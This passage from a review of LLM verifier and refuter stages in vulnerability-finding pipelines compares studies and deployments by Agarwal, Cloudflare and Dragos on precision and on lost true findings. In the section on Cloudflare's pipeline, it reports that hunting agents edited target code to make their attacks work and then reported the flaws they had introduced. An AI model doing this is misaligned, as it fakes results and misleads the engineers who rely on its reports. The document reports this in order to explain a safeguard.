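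The reported shares and the number of rejections imply that, in the full design, the system proposed 81 true and 62 false findings, then rejected five true and 14 false ones, which raised precision from 57% to 61%. The gain is probably real, because a stage that rejected findings at random would produce such a large gap between the two rejection rates only about 1% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the same flaws recurred across runs.

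The gain is modest because 48 of the 62 false findings got through. With 200 candidates, 50 of them true, the same shares would raise precision from 25% to 29%, compared with 43% for the lenient refuter in the earlier examples. Adding the rules to the verifier raised the caught share and lowered the kept share but left the odds factor almost unchanged, as a stricter cut-off might do. The verifier alone rejected ten false findings and one true one. The full design rejected 2.8 false findings for each true one, which is worthwhile only if missing a true finding is less than 2.8 times as bad as checking a false one.

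Moutesidis had also set a limit on that loss in advance. The full design had to keep at least 90% of the true findings, shown with 95% confidence. This is a non-inferiority test, which requires the data to rule out a large loss, whereas an ordinary test only checks for a significant one. The full design kept 76 of 81 true findings (93.8%), but it failed the test because the lower confidence bound was 87.5%. A stage with a true retention rate of 87.5% would still keep at least 76 of 81 about one time in 20. To pass, the design could have lost at most three true findings.

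One of the five losses has a known cause. To protect credentials, the system had blacked out part of the captured evidence, including the text that identified whose account was involved. The verifier required a verbatim quotation of that text, so it rejected a finding that the agent had demonstrated. Fixing this would have reduced the losses to four, which was still one too many.

Claude Opus graded all 561 candidates without knowing which ones the system had rejected. It belongs to the same model family as the agents it graded, so they may share misconceptions. Errors shared by the grader and the verifier would make the verifier look better, because a true finding wrongly rejected would count as a false one caught, and a false finding accepted would count as a true one kept. Moutesidis planned a blind human review, which had not taken place when the paper appeared, and treats the figures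 for precision and kept share as provisional until that review is done.

### Fixed rules and structured argument

Analysts match the behaviour described in security companies' malware reports to the attack techniques listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue. In this task, a candidate is a claim that a report describes a certain technique. *MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to propose techniques for 55 reports, then checked its claims with fixed rules. A claim had to cite evidence that the malware did something, or in some cases could do it. Background information and advice to defenders did not count.

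The comparison used the same GPT-4o answers with and without the check, so run-to-run variation can't explain the difference in results. The check removed 25 false claims and three true ones. Average precision rose from 36.6% to 38.4%, and average recall fell from 30.8% to 30.2%. The rise in precision corresponds to multiplying the odds that a claim is true by about 1.08. The paper does not report what share of the true claims the check kept or what share of the false ones it caught, but 438 claims remained afterward, which suggests roughly 98% and 8%.

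Unlike the rules in Moutesidis's system, these rules filtered out some claims, removing eight false ones for each true one. But the reference labels don't list every technique in each report, so some of the 25 claims counted as false may have been correct. The same 55 reports were also used to design the system, so the results may overstate how well it works.

A rule can also give the right verdict for an indirect reason. In one case, GPT-4o claimed that some malware sent stolen data over an alternative protocol, although no protocol appeared in the report. The check rejected the claim because the technique had ranked low in the search for candidates and matched none of the expected concepts. The check could reject a true claim with a low search rank in the same way.

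Jin and Shin (2026), in *ARBITRA*, tested whether a different kind of check would lose fewer true claims. Three models propose techniques for a report, and the system accepts any technique that all three propose. For each of the others, the models write arguments for and against it, and another model rates the strength of each argument from 0 to 1. A formula turns the ratings into a score:

score = ½ + ½(*S* − *A*)

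*S* is the combined strength of the supporting arguments, and *A* is that of the attacking ones. To combine several arguments, the formula subtracts each strength from 1, multiplies the results and subtracts the product from 1. Supporting arguments with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 give *S* = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the only attacking argument has a strength of 0.7, the candidate scores 0.55 and passes the threshold of 0.5. Models can also rebut an argument, and if a rebuttal lowers the attacking argument's strength from 0.7 to 0.14, the score rises to 0.83.

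This gives each candidate a defence, which a refutation stage usually lacks. In one case, a model falsely argued that a report contained no evidence for a technique. Another model rebutted the argument, and the technique passed with a score of 0.912. The score is calculated exactly from the strengths of the arguments, but those strengths are still a model's opinions.

Jin and Shin then replaced the arguments with one call to a verifier and left the proposed candidates unchanged. These are the averages for 31 reports from TRAM2, a public dataset:

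| Check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Structured argument | 72.2% | 63.5% |
| One call to GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% | 46.0% |
| One call to the best of the three proposing models | 72.0% | 42.2% |

Precision was almost the same, so the single verifiers rejected many true techniques and gained nothing for it.

Jin and Shin had trained the three models on examples with written reasons for each technique, and the advantage depended on this training. With untrained models, structured argument had slightly lower recall than a single verifier (34.2% against 37.9%). On AnnoCTR, another dataset, structured argument had higher precision than GPT-4o-mini (59.3% against 52.1%) but about the same recall. It also uses many more model calls. Jin and Shin did not compare it with a vote among several verifiers, so the extra calls may explain part of the benefit.

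They also tested reports with misleading passages or disguised wording and concluded that such noise makes a single verifier more sceptical. The GPT-4o-mini results give little support to this, since the single verifier's recall was 44.0% to 47.5% on the altered reports and 46.0% on the originals. Recall with structured argument fell from 63.5% to between 54.5% and 57.6%, which narrowed its lead over the single verifier.

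### Claims attached to the wrong item

An agent that compares several products may choose one and then describe it with another's features, or with features that the user merely asked for. Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, tested several ways to detect this error on 274 claims from shopping tasks, of which 118 were correct and 156 wrong. The table gives the results as a filter would have produced them, starting from a precision of 43%:

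| Verifier | Correct claims kept | Wrong claims caught | *s*/(1 − *c*) | Precision after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, chosen item's evidence only | 85% | 59% | 2.1 | 61% |
| Language model, evidence from any source | 89% | 63% | 2.4 | 64% |
| Language model that must cite support or drop the claim | 79% | 79% | 3.7 | 74% |
| Small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim | 60% | 84% | 3.8 | 74% |
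| Probe of the agent's internal state | 63% | 92% | 7.5 | 85% |

All five have much higher odds factors than Moutesidis's verifier. One likely reason is that the question is narrower. A product's listing is usually enough to tell whether it has a certain feature, while a security finding can depend on code or settings that the captured evidence doesn't include.

The verifiers in the third and fourth rows give the same precision, but the small model drops 22 more correct claims, so teams need to look at the kept share as well as the odds factor.

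The probe is a simple classifier that Zhu and colleagues trained on labelled claims. It reads the agent's internal activations just before the agent states a value, so using it requires access to those activations. It also drops more than a third of the correct claims.

Zhu and colleagues also varied what happens after a rejection. One version deleted the claims that the probe flagged. The other corrected a claim if it could find the right value in the chosen item's evidence, and otherwise usually deleted it. Both versions reduced the share of shopping tasks with such an error from 51.4% to 5.3%. Responses contained 59% as many claims as before with correction, and 36% with deletion alone. This supports adding a third verdict that sends a repairable finding back for revision.

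On a set of customer-service tasks for a telecom company, deletion reduced the share of tasks with an error from 52.4% to 1.6%, but correction left it at 47.6%. Correction is useful only if the evidence contains a suitable replacement. Zhu and colleagues measured the remaining errors mainly with their own detection method and checked only some by hand, so these figures may favour their system.

### Filtering alerts from code scanners

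Static-analysis tools scan code for suspicious patterns without running it, and many of their alerts are false. A model that filters these alerts works much like a refuter, except that a conventional program proposes the candidates. Researchers can also label every alert, including those the model rejects, and so measure both shares.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat, each alone and in three agent programs, Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent, which let the model explore the code. A neutral prompt asked whether an alert was a real vulnerability or a false positive. On the OWASP Benchmark, a set of small artificial programs, four scanners together flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. Claude in SWE-agent reduced this to 6.3%. This figure does not measure how many real vulnerabilities Claude rejected.

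The researchers therefore labelled 50 alerts from real Java projects, 19 true and 31 false. The counts below follow from their percentages, and some totals are lower because results for a few alerts are missing:

| Model and agent | Real vulnerabilities kept | False alarms caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, OpenHands | 19 of 19 | 12 of 31 | 38% → 50% |
| Claude, OpenHands | 17 of 19 | 21 of 31 | 38% → 63% |
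| Claude, Aider | 15 of 19 | 23 of 30 | 39% → 68% |
| DeepSeek, no agent | 8 of 19 | 21 of 31 | 38% → 44% |
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 6 of 18 | 28 of 30 | 38% → 75% |

GPT-5 reached the highest precision in the table by rejecting two thirds of the real vulnerabilities. DeepSeek, used with the same agent and the same neutral question, rejected none of them. A model can therefore be a very strict refuter without being asked to be sceptical.

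In the Java projects, DeepSeek without an agent and Claude in OpenHands caught the same number of false alarms, but Claude kept more than twice as many real vulnerabilities. DeepSeek removed more false alarms from the OWASP Benchmark without an agent than with one, but a team that chose to run it without an agent for that reason would have discarded 11 of the 19 real vulnerabilities in those Java projects.

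The best result came from five C and C++ projects with flaws that were fixed after Claude's training data ended, so Claude could not have memorised the fixes. Claude in SWE-agent rejected 21 of the 22 false alerts and only one of the 28 true ones, which multiplied the odds that a remaining alert was true by about 21. With a plain prompt, Claude rejected eight of the false alerts. Xiong and Zhang attribute most of the improvement to following the code across files and working in several steps. However, the alerts included problems such as suspicious comments and unused code, which may be easier to judge than whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. The researchers also fully tested only this combination of agent and model on these projects, and in the Java sample it had kept 14 of 19 real vulnerabilities.

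Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, used 433 alarms from software at the Chinese company Tencent. Developers had confirmed 105 of them as real bugs, a base rate of 24%. The researchers tried several methods with each of four models. Here are the results for Claude Opus 4:

| What the model received | Kept share | Caught share | Precision | *s*/(1 − *c*) |
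|---|---|---|---|---|
| A basic prompt | 83% | 26% | 26% | 1.1 |
| Examples of real and false alarms | 74% | 72% | 46% | 2.6 |
| A large amount of surrounding code | 72% | 89% | 68% | 6.5 |
| Conditions from program analysis | 88% | 94% | 83% | 15 |

The basic prompt barely raised precision for any of the four models. In the last method, LLM4PFA, conventional program analysis finds the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the suspected bug, and the model judges whether they can all be true together. With LLM4PFA, Claude kept more real bugs than with the basic prompt and caught over three times as many false alarms, a combination that changing the prompt's strictness could not have produced.

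Across the four models, LLM4PFA removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms but also rejected 12% to 25% of the real bugs. With Claude, it rejected 13 of the 105 real bugs and let through 19 false alarms, while with GPT-4o it rejected 26 and let through six. Switching from Claude to GPT-4o would therefore remove 13 more false alarms but lose 13 more real bugs. Few teams would want that exchange, since developers at Tencent spend only 10 to 20 minutes checking an alarm.

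True alarms were probably rarer in practice than in the study. Du and colleagues excluded many false alarms that lacked enough code to analyse, and they estimate that over 90% of all alarms were false. If 10% were true and Claude kept the same proportions of true and false alarms, precision after filtering would be about 63% instead of 83%. The study also covered only three types of bug. One older classifier in the comparison reached 76% accuracy by rejecting every alarm, including all the real bugs.

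A filter also needs a rule for technical failures. If a model call fails, times out or returns malformed output, *QASecClaw* (2026) keeps the whole batch of alerts. Without such a rule, an outage could cause the filter to reject real bugs, much as failed database searches could count against genuine references in HALLMARK.

### The studies side by side

None of these studies reports telling the checker to disprove each finding, as VulnHunter's prompt does. FALCA's falsifiers do search for evidence against an answer, but the experiments with them measured only final scores. The results below are therefore evidence about checking stages in general and don't show whether telling the checker to disprove a finding works better than asking it a neutral question. Base rates also differ between the studies, so a larger rise in precision does not by itself mean a better check.

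| Study and check | Told to disprove? | Kept share | Caught share | Precision | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moutesidis, verifier and rules | Not stated | 94% | 23% | 57% → 61% | Accuracy by human grading |
| She and colleagues, fixed rules | No | About 98% (estimate) | About 8% (estimate) | 37% → 38% | Techniques missing from the labels |
| Jin and Shin, one call to GPT-4o-mini | Not stated | Unknown | Unknown | 71%, against 72% with structured argument | Kept and caught shares |
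| Zhu and colleagues, cite or drop | Not stated | 79% | 79% | 43% → 74% | Precision at the error rate of ordinary use |
| Xiong and Zhang, GPT-5 in OpenHands, Java | No | 33% | 93% | 38% → 75% | Agreement between labellers |
| Xiong and Zhang, Claude in SWE-agent, C and C++ | No | 96% | 95% | 56% → 96% | Other agents and models |
| Du and colleagues, Claude with a basic prompt | Not stated | 83% | 26% | 24% → 26% | Bugs the scanner missed |
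| Du and colleagues, Claude with program analysis | Not stated | 88% | 94% | 24% → 83% | Bugs the scanner missed |

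## Results from pipelines used on real software

Three developers have published figures from refutation stages used on software whose flaws nobody had listed in advance: Agarwal, working alone; Cloudflare, which provides network and security services to millions of internet applications; and Dragos, which makes security software for industrial plants. All three tell their refuters to disprove each candidate, as VulnHunter does, whereas the ablation studies do not report using such an instruction. None of the three developers had a full set of correct answers to check the rejections against.

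### One researcher and seven targets

Agarwal's campaign lasted 31 days and cost about $250 in model subscriptions, not counting the researcher's time. Its seven targets included software libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. Agents first collected each project's past vulnerabilities and noted which parts of the code changed most often. At least three hunting agents then searched separate areas, and each had to explain why its own findings might not be exploitable.

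In its final form, the pipeline put each candidate through up to four stages:

- In stage A, two agents argued against the candidate and one argued for it. The two opponents saw only the claim.
- In stage B, three agents argued against it and two for it. One opponent saw the whole case so far, another saw only the claim, and the third, a stronger model, saw a selective summary.
- In stage C, agents tested the candidate by running code and reviewed its severity. They lowered eight of the nine severity scores that Agarwal tracked.
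- In stage D, a model from another family read a short summary and wrote its own critique.

The pipeline rejected about 135 of roughly 171 security candidates, or 79%, and kept about 36. Agarwal estimates that stage A removed 63% of the candidates and stage B 42% of the rest. Those rates imply about 134 rejections, and Agarwal credits stage D with about five more. The sum is slightly higher than the reported total because some projects had several rounds of searching, which Agarwal later merged. Agarwal assigned the rejections to stages afterwards, and nobody else checked the assignments. On the two projects that used the settled procedure, the pipeline rejected 25 of 30 candidates, or 83%.

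The security findings led to four CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Two were in libfuse, a library for building file systems, one was in lcms2 and one was in OpenSSL. Maintainers also merged eight security-related fixes without CVEs. If each of these twelve outcomes came from a different candidate, at least a third of the 36 survivors were real defects. Precision may have been much higher, since some findings were still under review or private discussion. The paper's total of more than 36 outcomes is a different count, which includes over 20 defects in specifications and three compiler bugs.

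Results on the C++ standard were very different. About 20 of the roughly 23 defects that agents proposed were real, so the refuters had little to reject. One false candidate had persuaded several agents from the same model family. It reported a deliberate design decision as a defect, and the only record of that decision was in a proposal's list of changes between drafts. As with three of the rejected curl reports, the fact that ruled it out was in a document outside the text under review.

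Agarwal found some benefit from using a second model family. In the libfuse work, OpenAI's Codex found errors in three of 19 proposed fixes that Claude agents had approved, and three bugs that those agents had missed. Additional Claude agents did not find these problems, which suggests that the benefit came from more than an extra review. Still, 19 fixes from one project are too few to give a reliable rate.

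### A false flaw that ten reviewers confirmed

During the first OpenSSL campaign, which used more than 80 agents, one candidate finding was a supposed padding oracle. In this type of flaw, a program responds differently to well-formed and malformed encrypted messages, which lets an attacker learn secret content by sending many altered messages and watching the responses. All ten agents assigned to review the candidate, including one on a stronger model, confirmed it. Another agent, in a new session, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. OpenSSL returned identical values in the two cases that used a wrong key, so an attacker could not have told those cases apart.

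The reviewers had all assumed that valid padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key. The assumption holds for the original message, but an altered message can have valid padding by chance and still yield a wrong key. A later integrity check then fails, and the result looks the same as if the padding had been invalid.

This failure happened before Agarwal made testing mandatory, so it is evidence about refuters that rely on reading and argument, not about the final pipeline. It resembles the unanimous errors of Kohli's nine judges. Agarwal attributes part of the failure to habits carried over from work on the C++ standard, where agents could only reason about the text. After the failure, Agarwal also wrote 56 rules for the agents, and about 30 of them applied to wolfSSL, another encryption library.

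The tests can also be wrong. On wolfSSL, one test seemed to confirm that the library leaked information, but it had detected the result of its own calculation. Agarwal then added a rule that tests must measure the target's behaviour, not their own.

Agarwal presents the later campaigns as tentative evidence that the method improved. The first OpenSSL campaign produced no CVE from more than 80 agents, the libfuse campaign produced two from about 15, and a second OpenSSL campaign produced one. Agarwal writes that the second OpenSSL campaign began on March 29, 2026, but OpenSSL (2026) states in its security advisory that Agarwal reported the flaw on March 18. Unless one of the dates is wrong, the flaw came from earlier work and can't be evidence for the revised method. The choice of target also matters, since more than 80 agents produced no CVE in Google Chrome. Agarwal acknowledges that the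 effects of target choice, the operator's growing experience and the changing procedure can't be separated.

### A real flaw that every refuter rejected

The lcms2 overflow, which the refuters marked "DO NOT FILE" until another agent found a much smaller trigger, is the opposite error.

The refuters' objection was reasonable if an attack really needed a 174-megabyte file, but they had shown only that one way of triggering the flaw was impractical. To reject the claim, they needed to show that no smaller file would work. A rule requiring evidence for each rejection might not have helped, because the refuters had a specific technical reason. The rule would have had to require evidence that the reason applied to every possible attack.

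There is independent evidence that the flaw was real. *A 992-Byte PDF That Crashes Poppler* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the library's maintainer had already fixed the code in February and March 2026 but had not released the fix. *Bug 2459420 (CVE-2026-41254)* (Red Hat, 2026) lists Red Hat's fixes in July and August for many versions of its Linux system and of OpenJDK, a widely used implementation of Java. Red Hat rated the flaw as medium, but Agarwal commented on the same page that the US National Vulnerability Database had rescored it as high, at 7.5 out of 10.

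Agarwal had also reported the flaw privately to the lcms2 project, which closed the report without engaging with it. In *lcms2 <= 2.18 CubeSize() integer overflow*, sam, a contributor to a security mailing list, noted that the project deletes security advisories unread because so many are spam. Other people's false reports can therefore cause a maintainer to miss a true one, however carefully its sender checked it.

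Agarwal concludes from these cases that unanimity among agents should not raise confidence in a verdict. This fits the research on correlated errors, but the cases alone can't establish it, because they stand out for having gone wrong. To learn how informative unanimity is, Agarwal would also have to count the unanimous verdicts that were right.

The pipeline had no stage for restoring rejected findings, so Agarwal had to overrule it to recover the lcms2 flaw. Agarwal suggests sending every unanimous rejection to an agent in a new session with instructions to confirm the finding, much like the second round in the tool Mantis. Neither project has published a test of this. The lcms2 flaw is one known false rejection among about 135, but Agarwal did not measure recall, so there could be more.

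### Cloudflare's finders and judges

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (June 2026) describes a much larger pipeline, with a discovery system that had scanned 128 code repositories and a second system that judges the findings. Reconnaissance agents first map a repository and identify likely threats. Hunting agents, which can compile and run code, then each look for one class of attack. Cloudflare tells them to report even minor weaknesses, because several may combine into a serious attack.

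In Cloudflare's pipeline, a hunting agent can't file a finding until it has stated who the attacker is and what security boundary the attack crosses. This rule was introduced to stop empty findings such as "a user with permission to write to the database can write to the database". Ordinary code then checks that the files named in the finding exist and that the proposed test and patch parse as code. After these checks, a separate agent tries to disprove the finding. This agent can't report findings of its own, so it has no other task to distract it.

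Every confirmed finding must come with a test that demonstrates the flaw in the original code. Cloudflare found that agents would otherwise edit the code to make their attack work and then report the flaw they had created. Cloudflare says it treats a finding without a working test as fake, but the system has a separate category for plausible findings that a person needs to reproduce. Agents can also request missing equipment, such as a virtual machine with a particular operating system, and the system runs the task again once a person supplies it.

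Surviving findings go to the judging system, which uses a different model. The system merges duplicates, then searches Cloudflare's internal documentation, configuration and issue tracker to find out whether an attacker could reach each flaw in a running service. Such checks might have filtered out many of the reports to curl that described real bugs but not vulnerabilities.

The figures up to June were:

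| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | about 12,057 |
| In the judging system, including findings from another scanner | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Sent to a queue for wrong-repository or low-risk findings | 1,154 |
| Left for engineering teams | 7,245 |

About 8,700 raw candidates did not pass validation. This total includes the refuter's rejections, but also duplicates, findings that needed manual reproduction and bugs that Cloudflare handled elsewhere. The system greatly reduced the engineers' workload, but much of the reduction came from removing repeated findings, which does not show whether those findings were true.

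The two-model design also applies less widely than it first appears, because one model runs the whole discovery system, including both the hunting agents and the refuter that first filters their findings. A month earlier, Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had recommended a reviewer with a different prompt and a different model. It reported that putting two agents in disagreement worked much better than telling one to be careful, but gave no measurements. By September, Cloudflare was offering a version of the pipeline to selected customers. According to *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*, by Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber model does the reconnaissance, hunting and validation in this service. Cloudflare's staff check the results before customers see them.

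### Why a falling rejection rate is hard to read

Over time, Cloudflare's first validation step went from rejecting 40% of candidates to rejecting 11%, and the share that survived as high-quality findings rose from 35% to 58%. Cloudflare attributes both changes to the reconnaissance agents, which gave the hunting agents better information about each codebase.

Better hunting is a plausible explanation, but a refuter that had become too lenient could produce the same fall. Suppose, ignoring duplicates, that the refuter started with the shares of the lenient refuter in the earlier examples, keeping 90% of true candidates and catching 60% of false ones. A rejection rate of 40% would then imply a base rate of 40% and a precision of 60% after filtering. Here are two ways the rejection rate could have fallen to 11%:

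| What changed | Base rate | Caught share | Precision after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (40% rejected) | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| The hunting agents improved | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| The refuter became worse at catching false candidates | 40% | 12% | 40% |

Cloudflare's reconnaissance document helps hunting agents avoid obvious mistakes, but later agents also receive it, so an error in it could mislead both. If the document wrongly describes an internal service as open to the public, a hunting agent may report a false flaw and the refuter may accept it.

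The judging system's results offer some support for Cloudflare's explanation. After removing duplicates, the system had 8,399 findings left, and it sent only 14% of them to the queue for misdirected or low-risk findings. If most of these findings were false, the judge, a different model with access to production information, would probably have set aside more. But models used as judges often accept too much, so this evidence is weaker than a human review of a random sample.

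### Why Cloudflare gives no false-negative rate

Cloudflare does not report what share of real flaws its system misses, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real codebase and any figure would be speculative. Instead, it tracks whether repeated scans still find new bugs, which they do, and whether the scans cover more combinations of code area and attack type.

This is a good reason not to state recall, but it does not apply to the refuter's kept share. Cloudflare could estimate that share by auditing a sample of the rejected candidates. It could also look for rejected candidates that a later scan finds again and confirms. The pipeline stores its results in a database and gives findings stable labels across scans, which should make such cases easier to find.

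The search may well miss more flaws than the refuter wrongly rejects. Cloudflare reports that one run of its early, single-session tool found only about half the bugs that several runs would find. If a search finds half of all flaws and the refuter keeps 90% of those, recall falls from 50% to 45%. A perfect refuter would recover only those five percentage points, and running the search again could recover much more. The bugs that a single run found also tended to be simpler, so a pipeline could keep nearly all its true candidates and still miss most of the subtle flaws.

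Cloudflare found that an error from a model provider can arrive as ordinary text, making a failed task look like one that finished and found nothing. Its system now checks the response text and repeats any hunting task that ends without a finding.

### Dragos's bare claims

Dragos scanned its own products with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Dragos' *Refuted by Default* describes a pipeline in which hunting agents report every plausible flaw and are not allowed to filter their own findings. The pipeline then merges duplicates, because one early run had performed 720 checks on about 40 distinct patterns.

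In Dragos's pipeline, the refuter receives only a file, a line number and a guess at the severity. It looks for anything that defeats the claim, such as a login check or code that never runs, and rejects the claim if the outcome is still uncertain. Dragos hides the hunting agent's reasoning because a refuter given a persuasive argument tends to accept it. According to Dragos, this design improved the quality of the results more than everything else combined.

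Dragos published no measurements to support that judgement. The design both withholds the reasoning from the refuter and has it reject doubtful claims. The first change mostly made Cai and colleagues' judges stricter, and the second also makes a refuter stricter. Engineers would see fewer false findings from a stricter refuter even if it were no better at telling them from real ones, so their experience can't show whether it has improved at that.

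Bare claims also led to inconsistent verdicts at first, because each refuter had to work out for itself which parts of the system trusted one another and what protections already existed. One would reject a claim after finding a login check, while another would accept an almost identical claim because it had missed the same check. Dragos solved this by giving all its agents a shared document that lists entry points, trust boundaries, sensitive operations, data flows and existing protections. The refuter therefore gets facts about the system without the argument for the finding. As with Cloudflare's reconnaissance document, a mistake in the shared document could mislead every refuter.

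Dragos's choice to reject doubtful claims is surprising for a company that scans its own code, since this default suits flaws that do little harm if missed. Its software monitors networks that control power, water and gas, where a missed flaw could do serious harm. The company argues that engineers would stop using a noisy tool within a week. If so, a false report carries some risk that engineers will never see any later findings, which makes a strict refuter easier to justify.

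Dragos's largest sweep covered 63 repositories and used about 6,900 agents over three days. Panels of refuters voted on 2,094 candidates and rejected about 79%, leaving 440. Critical claims faced more refuters than medium ones, but Dragos doesn't give the voting rule, so the effect of the extra refuters is unclear. If a single refuter could veto a claim, the extra refuters would make critical findings the most likely to be lost, whereas under majority rule they could protect those findings.

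Reproducible crashes skip the panel. Dragos reports that its tests of file parsers, which mostly produced crashes, had the best yield of the whole programme.

Later sweeps use the stored rejections from earlier ones, so agents do not recheck the same false candidates. This could save a lot of time, but it may also make a false rejection permanent. If Agarwal's pipeline had worked this way, its rejection of the lcms2 flaw might have discouraged later searches for a smaller trigger. A safer system would record the reason for each rejection and reopen the case when the relevant code or the proposed attack changes.

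### Ten attack chains on a live system

After the sweep, an agent combined the surviving findings into ten attack chains, each a series of flaws that could take an attacker further than any one of them alone. Other agents tried each chain on a running copy of the same software release. Five chains worked fully, four worked partly, and one failed because the deployed configuration blocked a step that had seemed possible from the source code.

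So the refuters had let through errors that only the running system exposed. But the result doesn't mean that half of the surviving findings were false, because a chain fails if any one of its steps fails. A three-step chain in which each step had an independent 80% chance of working would work only 51% of the time. Dragos also chose these findings because they could be combined, so they were not a random sample of the 440.

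Another agent then judged the written case for each chain. It looked for exaggerated severity, hidden assumptions about the attacker's access, and tests that demonstrated a different flaw from the one claimed. One chain passed as written, and eight went back with corrections. Before these checks, Dragos's system had rated eight of the ten chains critical. Afterwards, it rated two critical, seven high and one medium. Agarwal's reviewers had likewise lowered most severity scores.

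The published results are inconsistent about the tenth chain. A table lists one chain as rejected at judgement, but the text describes the failed chain as reaching engineers with a smaller, demonstrated effect. Either way, simply keeping or rejecting each chain would have worked badly, because most chains combined a real problem with an overstated claim, and correcting the claim preserved the useful part.

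A separate series of live tests reduced 1,174 raw findings to 313 distinct tickets. Agents produced a working demonstration for 86 of them, or 27%. If all the demonstrations were sound, 27% is a lower limit on precision, because some of the other 227 tickets may also be real.

### A faulty test setup and a wrong answer key

One live-testing run used 748 agents and 68.7 million tokens and confirmed no findings. Dragos discovered that the test account lacked permission to reach the code under test, so every attempt stopped at an access check before exercising the suspected flaw. A second run on the same candidates, with the account corrected, used 3.7 million tokens and confirmed 12 findings, four of them critical.

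A pipeline that treated every failed demonstration as a refutation would have discarded all 12 findings. Better refuters could not have prevented this, because the error was in the test environment. A pipeline should therefore confirm that a harmless request reaches the relevant code before it tests any finding. If every test in a run fails, the setup should also be checked before anyone accepts the results.

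Dragos also checked more directly whether its methods were losing findings. Before using a scanning method on new code, it required the method to rediscover at least four of six known attack chains without seeing the answers. This tests the search and the refuter together, so a failure does not show which one lost the finding. Six cases also give only a rough estimate of recall. A method that found four would have a measured recall of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 90%. Known chains may also be easier to find than undiscovered ones.

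One of the six entries in the answer key was wrong. It described a flaw in how a service read XML, a common data format. A refuter ran the suspected attack against the exact version of the software component in use, and the component's default settings blocked the attack. Dragos corrected the answer key and now expects its methods to reject that entry.

The case is good evidence for letting a refuter run tests, since the refuter overturned a claim that experts had accepted. It also shows why evaluators should investigate disagreements before counting them as errors. If Dragos had trusted the answer key, it would have recorded a correct rejection as an error and might then have made the refuter more lenient.

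For everyday use, Dragos built a smaller version that reviews only a developer's latest changes and the code they affect. Dragos tested it by reintroducing known vulnerabilities as ordinary-looking changes and mixing in clean ones. The tool was allowed at most one defensible finding per clean change. Dragos reports that it passed, with medians of five dollars and 11 minutes, but gives no detection rate for the planted flaws, so the published results address false alarms but not missed vulnerabilities.

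### What the counts can and can't establish

The headline rates of Agarwal and Dragos are both 79%, but they measure different things. Dragos merged repeated findings before sending them to its refuters, and it told the refuters to reject when unsure. Agarwal combined several projects and procedures, some of which had changed during the campaign. Cloudflare's total mixes rejected candidates with duplicates and unresolved cases. A table makes the differences clearer:

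| | Agarwal | Cloudflare | Dragos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | About 171 | 20,799 | 2,094 in the largest sweep |
| Survivors | About 36 | About 12,057 | 440 |
| Evidence that survivors were real | Four CVEs and eight other merged fixes | A test with each finding, but no published precision | Ten chains tried on a live system |
| True findings known to have been lost, at least for a time | One, in lcms2 | None reported | 12, in a separate run with a faulty setup |
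| Kept share of the refuter | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The reports give good evidence that pipelines can reduce thousands of candidates to a list that engineers can work through. They are also useful because each developer describes refuter mistakes that a single accuracy figure would not show. But none of them shows how many true findings the engineers never saw.

Even the precision of the surviving findings is uncertain, although a company can measure it by sampling. Six outside security firms did most of the assessments of 1,752 findings rated high or critical in Anthropic's scan of open-source projects. The assessors judged 90.6% real and 62.4% at least high in severity. Disputes over these rates, such as VulnCheck's with Anthropic, are easier to settle when a company publishes how it counted each outcome. Neither Cloudflare nor Dragos has published a comparable sample.

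Measuring how many true candidates were lost to rejection would cost little compared with the scans. Dragos's panels rejected 1,654 candidates. If auditors tested 150 of these at random and found none to be true, Dragos could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 2% of the rejected candidates, or 33, were true. Agarwal's pipeline rejected so few candidates that a team could retest them all.

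An audit would still not isolate the effect of telling a refuter to disprove each finding, because other parts of all three pipelines changed too, including the hunting agents' information, the tests and the models. Dragos's repeated live test comes closest to a controlled comparison, but it kept the candidates and pipeline the same and corrected the setup, so it measured how much the setup mattered rather than the refuter.

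The same approach could work for the refuter's prompt. A team could give its stored candidates to one refuter with a neutral question and to another with an instruction to disprove them, using the same model and information. It would then need to investigate only the candidates on which the two disagreed, because the others would affect both refuters' results equally. If the disproving prompt rejected 100 extra candidates and 20 of them were true, the instruction would have removed four false findings for each true one it lost.
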